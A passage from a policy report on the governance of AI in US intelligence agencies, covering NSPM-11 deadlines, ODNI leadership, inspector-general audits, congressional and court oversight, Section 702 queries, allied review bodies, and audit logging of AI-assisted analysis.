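| 3 September | Revised directive on autonomous weapons | Secretary of war | No published revision found |
| 3 September | Plan for secure computing centres and an AI test range | President's science adviser and the budget director | Unclear |
| 3 October | Faster procurement from several suppliers | Secretary of war, DNI and agency heads | Unclear |
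| 3 October | Partnerships with companies to protect advanced AI | Secretaries of war and energy, DNI and NSA director | Unclear |
| 3 October | First steps towards shared data and models | Secretaries of war and energy, DNI and NSA director | No public sign |
| 3 October | First steps towards a reserve of outside AI experts | Office of Personnel Management | No public launch found |
| 3 October | AI training for national security staff | DNI and secretary of war | Unclear |
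| 3 October | Strategy for managing AI risk, with basic security practices | DNI, secretary of war and NSA director | Unclear |
| 3 October | Standard methods for testing AI | DNI, and the secretary of war through the NSA director | Unclear |

Officials may have met some deadlines without publishing the documents. By 3 October, they only had to develop the risk strategy and submit the testing methods, and White House officials review both before any publication. They may also have issued some documents in secret. The weapons directive was still pending on 24 July, according to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

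The governance policy matters most here because it could settle what replaces NSM-25's minimum practices. It must include reporting requirements and should be consistent "to the extent appropriate" with M-25-21, the budget office's guidance for AI outside national security. That guidance requires agencies to test high-impact AI and assess its effects before using it. If the new policy adopts the same requirements, intelligence agencies could regain safeguards similar to those they lost. But the word "appropriate" lets the policy's writers leave those requirements out.

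The Committee on National Security Systems, which has to help write the AI policy, was itself being reorganised. It deals with systems that process classified information or support military and intelligence missions. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Defends America’s Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026), a second memorandum re-established the committee in June. That memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), sets out the committee's structure and the NSA director's role in securing the systems. The reorganisation may have delayed the AI policy, though no official has given that as a reason.

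Until the policy appears, agencies have an order to adopt AI quickly but no public replacement for the old minimum practices. A cautious agency can keep following those practices voluntarily. The DNI could remove much of the uncertainty sooner by issuing a one-page notice that lists which parts of ICD 505 still apply.

### ODNI's framework and Clayton's two roles

In March 2026, Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* reported, citing an anonymous ODNI official, that the office was also developing its own policy framework and standards to speed up the use of AI for cybersecurity and other technology. The same modernisation effort included a shared store of security authorisations, which might save one agency from repeating another's work. There has been no later report that ODNI published the framework, and it is unclear whether it would amend, replace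 or add to ICD 505.

The project began under Tulsi Gabbard and is now the responsibility of Jay Clayton, who took office on 3 August, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). Clayton, a lawyer, has led the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and the federal prosecutors' office in Manhattan. Under ICD 505, ODNI is supposed to write most of the common guidance, so the layoffs there before Clayton arrived could prolong gaps in the rules for every agency.

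On 4 October, the day after NSPM-11's last deadline, the president gave Clayton a second job, leading an AI task force that the president calls the "Super Intelligence Force" (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal*, 2026). The task force reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, and will consult companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Clayton's new responsibilities as covering broad domestic technology and economic policy. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force is focusing on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, and that Clayton has received mostly positive reviews in Washington.

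Work in one job could help with the other. The task force includes Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, and Scott Kupor, who heads the Office of Personnel Management. Their organisations and Clayton's are responsible for much of what NSPM-11 requires, so the three officials could settle disagreements about it directly.

The jobs could also conflict. As DNI, Clayton wants the best commercial models for the agencies as soon as possible, but as head of the task force he has to put pressure on the companies that make them. If one of those companies behaved badly but had the only model that handled a rare dialect well, Clayton might treat it leniently to protect the intelligence, or give up the model to punish the company as a warning to others. No public evidence suggests that he has done either. A more ordinary danger is that a national debate about AI companies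 will leave him little time to fix the footnotes of ICD 505, even though analysts depend on them.

### Did the old rules slow adoption?

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes NSM-25 as an outdated document that "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and made agencies depend on single suppliers. Some version of this argument is plausible, because each assessment and approval takes time, and new models appear so often that an agency with a slow review may always be using an old one. Delay isn't necessarily safer, since a worse model also causes errors.

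However, the evidence that NSM-25 caused the delays is weak. The White House fact sheet gives no example of a project that the memorandum held up. When Ratcliffe complained in June 2026 about the CIA's slow purchases, NSM-25 was only 20 months old, so it can't explain why the CIA's process had become that slow. The fact sheet also presents as achievements the Pentagon's agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their products on its classified networks. The Pentagon announced those agreements in May 2026, while NSM-25 was still in force, so the memorandum evidently did not prevent it from using several suppliers.

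EPIC's main criticism is that NSPM-11 removed a framework with concrete steps for protecting people's rights and put nothing comparable in its place. This criticism has become more convincing since June, when a replacement was due within 90 days, because the deadline has passed without a public policy. But EPIC goes too far in arguing that most of the memorandum runs contrary to protecting rights, because much of it deals with testing, training and security.

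EPIC also objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although the law protects many noncitizens too. ICD 505 uses the broader term "U.S. person". NSPM-11's wording is careless, but it doesn't remove anyone's legal rights, because the memorandum requires agencies to follow applicable law. The risk is that officials will base new guidance on that wording and overlook the noncitizens it leaves out.

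In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz, two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, give separate assessments that are less hostile. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, because both presidents' memorandums make people responsible for the use of AI. This is true of the general principle, but analysts and auditors also need specific rules to apply, and the rescission put those rules in doubt.

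Horowitz worries more about trust. He argues that human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he doubts that this White House does. The problem is especially serious for intelligence agencies, because outsiders can rarely see whether officials follow a rule. An agency head who answers only to the president has little reason to admit a mistake that the president would prefer to ignore.

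Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, reads NSPM-11 as an attempt to pursue both speed and safeguards. The Biden administration sent new models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing. Under NSPM-11, the national security agencies develop their own ways to test models and write their requirements into contracts. Nguyen warns that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. The lack of public information on testing methods is therefore a serious gap, although the agencies may have good reasons to keep some details secret.

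NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance but doesn't settle whether companies, the executive, the courts or Congress should decide what surveillance is lawful. Nguyen also argues that Congress should decide. He wants lawmakers to write the surveillance ban and the mechanisms for testing and accountability into the annual defence and intelligence legislation, and to fund independent evaluation. Minimum practices set by statute would be slower to update as models change, but a president could not rescind them with a memorandum.

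## Oversight by inspectors general, legislatures and courts

Congress has put some rules on intelligence agencies' use of AI into law. Five kinds of overseer can also examine that use without taking orders from the officials they examine. Inspectors general work inside the agencies but also report to Congress, and the House and Senate each have an intelligence committee. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits for Congress, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews counterterrorism programmes, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves some kinds of surveillance in secret.

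| Overseer | What it can see | What it can demand | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | Nearly all records in their own agencies | Documents and interviews | Nothing directly |
| Intelligence committees | Classified programmes and budgets | Briefings, reports and testimony | A programme, by cutting its money or changing the law |
| GAO | Most federal records, but fewer on intelligence | Records, with weak means of enforcement | Nothing |
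| Privacy board | Classified counterterrorism programmes | Documents and interviews | Nothing |
| Surveillance court | What the government submits to it | Explanations and changes to procedures | Surveillance that needs its approval |

Inspectors general, legislatures and courts do not normally approve a model before an agency uses it. A model that mistranslates "training" as "leave" could stay in use for years without any of them testing it, unless somebody complained or an inspector general happened to choose it for an audit.

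### What inspectors general can reach

Twelve inspectors general oversee the 18 members of the intelligence community. One of them, the Intelligence Community Inspector General, covers programmes under the DNI's authority across all the agencies. By law, this office has "direct access" to any information it needs, however secret.

The Intelligence Community Inspector General often can't use its right of access to information. Its *Semiannual Report* (May 2026) describes substantive delays in obtaining information and explains that the office has no technical access of its own to most records outside ODNI. It has to ask the agency concerned, where the people who fetch the records may be close to the subject of the investigation or work for them. If inspectors suspected a manager of rewording a prompt until the model gave the desired answer, they might have to ask the manager's own office for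 the prompts.

The inspector general wants secure systems that would provide real direct access, and has asked Congress for authority to issue binding procedures where several inspectors' duties overlap. Currently, disputes that inspectors can't settle among themselves go to the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) and the head of the agency involved, both of whom may have an interest in the outcome. The DNI can also block the inspector general's investigations to protect vital national security interests, but must tell the intelligence committees why.

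The office covers about 120,000 people and roughly $100 billion of spending. At the end of March 2026 it had 12 audits and inspections under way. None of their public descriptions mentions AI, though one covers a sensitive programme that the report doesn't identify. The office had hired slightly more people than it had lost, but its lawyers faced "critical staffing challenges".

Inspectors general can also lose their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night, including those at the departments of defence, state and energy. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The NSA had an acting inspector general that spring. An acting inspector general has the same powers as a permanent one, but may hesitate to anger the people who decide on the permanent appointment if he or she hopes to get it.

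### Audits of intelligence agencies' AI

The Intelligence Authorization Act for 2023 required inspectors general to audit their agencies' adoption of AI by December 2024. The resulting audits are the largest set on the subject, and the published parts are mostly about delay.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024) found that the department's intelligence office had met one of the 13 requirements that applied to it, by appointing an official to lead its AI work. It could not complete 11 others until the Director of National Intelligence acted. The remaining requirement, a report to Congress, was the office's own responsibility and was more than a year overdue. The office was already using AI from other agencies but had no AI policies or procedures of its own and was not developing any. While it waited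 for the Director to act, it relied on general ethics frameworks and the department's guide to generative AI. Teri Donaldson, who signed the audit, was among the inspectors general dismissed the following month.

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA’s and FBI’s Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the FBI and the small intelligence office of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) were both in the early stages of integrating AI. Ten of the 15 provisions it checked depended on action by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Of the other five, the DEA office had completed four and the FBI three. Neither had sent Congress the required report on AI. The DEA office had one AI tool, supplied by another agency, while the FBI had written an AI policy, set up an ethics council and started an inventory of its AI uses.

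The most worrying finding at the FBI was that suppliers may have built AI into software it buys without making this clear, and that the FBI usually can't get the technical details it would need to check. If suppliers have done this, any inventory of the FBI's AI will be incomplete, and so will any audit that starts from it. The auditors also warned that changing policies could create a backlog of projects waiting for the ethics council. Four of their five recommendations were still open on 31 May 2025, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General.

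Less is public about the agencies that probably use AI most. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) summarizes its AI audit's findings in one sentence: the agency's arrangements for governing AI were "still evolving", and it could strengthen its oversight. The NSA accepted the recommendations, but the summary doesn't list them. An earlier review, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is classified. The DIA Office of the Inspector General's *Artificial Intelligence Capabilities for Intelligence Collection and Analysis* (2025) reports that auditors made ten recommendations on 20 December 2024 but doesn't describe them. By contrast, the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025)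 found that the Treasury's intelligence office had no AI capabilities.

These audits provide little evidence about whether the AI works. Congress had asked inspectors to look for barriers to "accelerated adoption" and to check compliance with a list of provisions. None of the published findings includes an error rate or links a wrong assessment to a model, and an agency could have passed every test while using a translation model that made serious mistakes. The findings also describe the agencies as they were in 2024, before ODNI issued ICD 505 and before much of the recent spread of AI.

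The audits may still have had some effect. The intelligence community inspector general's office says its discussions with Congress about ODNI's AI work led to several clauses in the authorization act for 2026.

### What the law requires of the DNI

Those clauses amended 50 U.S.C. 3334m, which sets out the DNI's duties on AI. The text that PolicyRisk reproduces has grown in three steps, and Congress was considering further changes in December 2026.

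| Intelligence authorization act | Status | Main AI provisions |
|---|---|---|
| For 2023 | Law since 23 December 2022 | The DNI must set AI policies, and inspectors must audit adoption |
| For 2024 | Law since 22 December 2023 | Those policies must cover monitoring, audits, documentation and when to retrain or retire a model |
| For 2026 | Law since 18 December 2025 | Testing standards, chief AI officers in every agency, and sharing of AI systems |
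| For 2027 | Bill | The House and Senate committees passed different versions |

The 2024 act gave the DNI one year to issue the policies. ODNI signed ICD 505, which cites this law, 26 days after the deadline. The directive left some of the required content for later, such as standards for documenting the data that agencies use to train models. The act also requires the DNI to "review or revise" each policy every year. Because either is enough, a director could comply by reviewing ICD 505 without removing its references to the rescinded NSM-25.

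The 2026 act comes closest to dealing with wrong output. The intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another official the DNI chooses, must set standards for testing models in proportion to their risk. The standards must cover machine translation, among other uses. Every agency head must track how well the agency's AI performs, including its efficacy and trustworthiness. A president can't rescind these duties with a memorandum. But the act sets no deadline for the testing standards and no penalty for ignoring them, and it doesn't require agencies to publish the results.

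The act requires the DNI's policies to apply, as far as possible, to publicly available models that agencies run on classified networks. It also states that its new paragraphs do not authorise officials to tell a supplier to alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint". An official might still claim that authority from another law, so the clause is not a ban.

The House intelligence bill for 2027 would establish a chief AI officer for the intelligence community and give the community's inspector general new powers, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The chief AI officer post already exists under ICD 505, but a DNI could abolish it because it depends only on a directive. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its version of the bill in May by 14 votes to 3, and the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its version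 on 20 July. *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, describes provisions in the Senate version as bringing transparency to the agencies' use of AI, including in potentially lethal decisions. By 8 December 2026, an intelligence act for 2027 was part of a much larger defence bill, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which was not yet law.

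### The committees and the GAO

The executive branch must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of its intelligence activities. Nobody outside the government has been able to establish who reviewed the CIA's first AI-generated report, but committee members can ask the agency. They can also refuse to fund a model, though they can't order an agency to switch it off.

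Much of that power is used out of public view. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* explains that the spending limits are in a classified schedule, which has the force of public law once Congress passes the act. Any senator may read the annex containing the schedule, subject to the Senate's secrecy rules, but the public may not. The committees could therefore have restricted an AI programme without outsiders knowing.

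The congressional committees' weakness is that they depend heavily on what the agencies tell them. For example, Congress asked for an account of each agency's AI by June 2023, but in late 2024 it still lacked the reports from the energy and justice departments. The audits mention no consequence for the delay. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will take over the committee chairs in January.

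The GAO has many more auditors than the intelligence committees have staff, and it has experience with AI in civilian and military programmes. But for decades it has had trouble getting access to intelligence agencies. It can't sue for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence, and agencies often argue that overseeing such matters is the intelligence committees' job. A request from one of those committees gives the GAO its best chance of getting access. The GAO has had an acting head since Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025.

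### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) had four members and one vacancy until 27 January 2025, when the president dismissed the three Democrats, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Fires Democrats from Privacy Oversight Board* (2025). One of them was Ed Felten, a computer scientist, so the board also lost technical knowledge.

The PCLOB legally needs at least three members to do business. Travis LeBlanc, another dismissed member, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that it can't act as a board with fewer. It still lacked a quorum in September, according to its *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

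The board still operates. PCLOB's *Events and Press* lists a 2026 report on Section 702, the surveillance law discussed below, and an April 2026 speech by the board's one remaining member, Beth Williams. But a single member can't provide the disagreement Congress wanted when it required members from more than one party. A full board could have examined how counterterrorism analysts use AI on Americans' messages. No other body has both access to classified programmes and a specific duty to report publicly on privacy.

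### Searching Americans' messages under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the NSA to intercept the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. The NSA can collect Americans' communications this way too, for example when a foreign general it is targeting emails an American cousin in Ohio.

Section 702 expired in June 2026, but Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that collection can continue until 17 March 2027 because the surveillance court's existing orders remain valid. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported at the time that the meaning of the lapse was in dispute. Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics want major reforms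 first, above all a warrant requirement. Guariglia (2026), in *EFF to Congress*, objects to attaching the renewal to a bill that Congress has to pass for other reasons.

The court usually reviews the programme once a year, including the rules for choosing targets, limiting what agencies keep about Americans, and running "queries", or searches of the stored messages. It doesn't approve each target or most searches. The statute defines a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve communications. Agencies must record the terms they use to look for Americans, and since 2024 FBI staff have generally needed approval from a supervisor or lawyer before such a search.

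This definition fits a search box better than a language model. If an analyst asks a chatbot for every message from the cousin by name, that is plainly a query about an American. If the analyst asks who in Ohio has discussed drone parts with the general, the question contains no name, but the answer may consist entirely of Americans' names. When a program summarises all 50,000 messages in a batch, nobody has chosen a search term. If 2 per cent of those messages involve an American, the table will contain 1,000 rows about Americans, but a count of search terms for Americans could still be zero.

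In October 2025, the Justice Department's inspector general described how FBI staff had used a filter to identify people in contact with a surveillance target. The department's lawyers decided that each use was a query, but the FBI had not treated these uses as queries, so it had not followed the record-keeping and approval rules for them. The filter was much simpler than a language model, and a model that generates its own search terms could cause the same failure on a larger scale.

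ICD 505 is broader than the statute. The special guidance that ODNI requires on US-person information covers what an AI system may produce as well as what goes into it, so it would apply to both the Ohio question and the batch run.

The attorney general's guidelines, which set out how each agency may collect, keep and share information about Americans, also apply to data that Section 702 doesn't cover. Agencies intercept many foreign communications abroad under Executive Order 12333. The surveillance court doesn't supervise this collection, and the June lapse didn't affect it. Agencies also buy commercial data. If an agency lawfully holds a phone's purchased location history, a public list of events at a mosque and one intercepted call, a model could combine them to show that a particular American attends the mosque and knows the caller. Analysts could do the same given enough time, but no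 agency has enough of them to do it for everyone in its files. ICD 505's instruction to consider such combinations applies to classification but not to privacy, which the directive leaves to the special guidance.

A warrant requirement would help with the search for the cousin by name, but it would do less about the other two searches unless Congress also covered results that identify Americans nobody searched for by name. Requiring a warrant before every batch run isn't practical, because nobody knows in advance which Americans will appear. Congress could instead let the program mask Americans' names automatically and require approval before an analyst unmasks one. The program would miss some names, so inspectors would have to test it.

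If Congress does nothing, new collection under Section 702 will stop in March, but messages already collected will stay in the databases for a time. Agencies could presumably keep running models on them under the existing rules until they have to delete them.

### Ordinary courts

Ordinary courts see few of these cases. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. A criminal defendant has a better chance, since prosecutors must disclose their use of Section 702 evidence. In one terrorism case, a federal judge in New York ruled that the FBI should have obtained a warrant before searching stored Section 702 messages for information about the defendant. The judge still allowed the evidence, and the ruling, made public in January 2025, doesn't bind other courts.

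An American whose name a model wrongly puts in an intelligence table will probably never learn of it, and so can't sue. According to ODNI's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* page, people in approved foreign countries can complain through a public authority at home about how American agencies handled data transferred from there. ODNI's privacy officer then investigates and can order a remedy. But complainants also have to suspect that something happened.

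### Britain, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands

Three of these four allies have an independent body that must approve some intrusive surveillance before it starts. All four have a specialist body that inspects afterwards.

| Country | Who approves before use | Who inspects afterwards | Published work on AI in intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A minister, then a judicial commissioner | Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office and a parliamentary committee | Alan Turing Institute study (2024) |
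| Canada | A minister, then the Intelligence Commissioner, for the signals agency; a court for the security service's warrants | National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) and a committee of parliamentarians | Signals agency's AI strategy; NSIRA review opened in 2025 |
| Australia | Ministers | Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, with a parliamentary committee for some matters | Independent Intelligence Review (published 2025), which discusses AI policy |
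| Netherlands | A minister, then an independent commission | A separate review committee | Review committee's report on automated open-source tools (2022) |

Approval in these countries mostly concerns how an agency gets data, as it does at the American surveillance court. A British judicial commissioner reviewing a warrant for bulk interception considers whether the collection is necessary and proportionate, but doesn't normally test the model that will later translate the messages.

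Dutch law goes further than the others because it regulates automated data analysis as a separate power. Under the 2017 intelligence act, agencies needed the minister's permission and the commission's approval for some analysis of intercepted metadata (who contacted whom, and when) if it was meant to identify people. A temporary law has since moved some checks from before an operation to during it, and let the review committee issue binding decisions. Checks during use suit AI better in one respect, because a model's errors often appear only when it processes real messages, but by then the agency has already examined people's data.

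The Dutch review committee also studied tools that automatically search and combine open sources, and concluded in 2022 that the legal safeguards were too weak for what such tools could reveal about people. The finding is relevant to any agency that calls material harmless because it is public.

The most useful published study of AI in intelligence assessments is British, though it comes from researchers rather than an overseer. The Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI, wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) for GCHQ, the British signals agency, and the government's central intelligence assessment staff. It found that AI could be very valuable to analysts facing large amounts of information, but that it adds uncertainty to assessments that are already uncertain. It recommends training senior readers to understand this and offering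 them short technical briefings before important decisions. Because the study is about how to communicate AI-assisted judgments, it doesn't measure how often British ones are wrong.

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) has started what may become the best official review of AI in national security. On 27 October 2025, it told ministers that it would examine how departments define, use and govern the technology. According to its notification letter, *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025), NSIRA has full and timely access to everything the departments hold except cabinet confidences, and it may ask for access to systems and carry out independent technical inspections. American inspectors have similar legal rights, but NSIRA announced from the start that it might inspect the systems as well as the policies.

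NSIRA's review is very broad, and the letter went to the coast guard and the food inspection agency as well as the signals and security services. The review is meant to set a baseline for later ones, so it may not examine any single use in depth. CJME reports that Canadian security agencies have used AI to translate documents and detect malware. NSIRA could check a sample of those translations against the originals, a kind of test that no published American audit has done. The letter gives no date for a final report.

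The *Communications Security Establishment Canada Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, the committee of parliamentarians and the Intelligence Commissioner as overseers of Canada's signals intelligence agency. *The Digitization of National Security*, a Canadian advisory report, argues that openness is essential to accountability and public trust. Secrecy is a poor reason for an agency to publish nothing about its uses of AI, because it can list them without revealing which messages it reads.

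Australia relies on ministers for approval more than the others do, so it depends more on inspection. Its inspector-general can enter agencies' premises and compel officials to answer questions. These powers are enough to investigate a bad translation if the office has staff who can detect it.

### Can an overseer reconstruct an AI-assisted judgment?

Critics argue that these powers are of little use if overseers can't work out how a model contributed to an assessment. Evidence from the United States supports them: the intelligence community's inspector general has no technical connection to most agencies' records, the FBI can't always tell whether a product contains AI, and the privacy board has lost its computer scientist. Neither an oversight committee nor ODNI's own evaluators can tell from a finished report what the model left out.

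Software can record far more of an analysis than people do. An analyst who skims an archive for a week leaves almost no record of which messages they skipped, and once they know the outcome, they may misremember in good faith why they reached a judgment. A program can automatically save everything a second team would need to repeat the analysis, along with each change the analyst made. An inspector could use that record to discover that a message about runway repairs never reached the model. They could also search it and find within seconds that a manager had tried 40 versions of a question and kept the last.

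These logs take up little space but would take a long time to read. If each of 50,000 messages produced a 10-kilobyte record, the whole batch would take up 500 megabytes, which fits on an old memory stick. At one minute per record, an inspector would need about 833 hours, or 21 working weeks, to read them all. An oversight office therefore needs people who can write a program to search the logs and choose a sample, and an auditor trained mainly in finance may not know how.

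Even a complete log doesn't show why a model gave an answer. It can include the model's explanation, but that may be misleading, as it was in the forecasting experiments on past events. An inspector can get better evidence by changing or removing one document and running the question again, provided the agency has kept the same model. If removing an informant's report changes the answer from "likely" to "unlikely", the report mattered, regardless of the model's explanation. An inspector can't run the same test on an analyst, who can't forget the report and start again. The inspector still has to ask the analyst why they accepted the model's answer, because the log won't show that.

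The critics are therefore right about what overseers can do at present, though agencies could do what the reply describes. ICD 505's rules on audits and traceability leave much to the agencies. But the DNI must by law specify what documents auditors should receive, so a director could require complete logs without waiting for Congress.

Such a rule would have to make agencies keep the logs long enough for inspectors to use them. ODNI's sourcing rules require agencies to keep chat transcripts cited in ordinary reports for at least one year, but inspectors often take longer than that. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the intelligence community's inspector general completed a review of ODNI's classification decisions that covered reports from the year ending in September 2023. If an agency had deleted its transcripts after one year, inspectors could not have obtained them at the end of that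 review.

The agency under investigation should also not be able to change the logs. It could automatically send a copy to a store that inspectors can read but agency managers can't alter, which would give the inspector general some of the direct access that the law already requires. The logs would contain Americans' names and analysts' private doubts, so inspectors' searches would need to be logged too.
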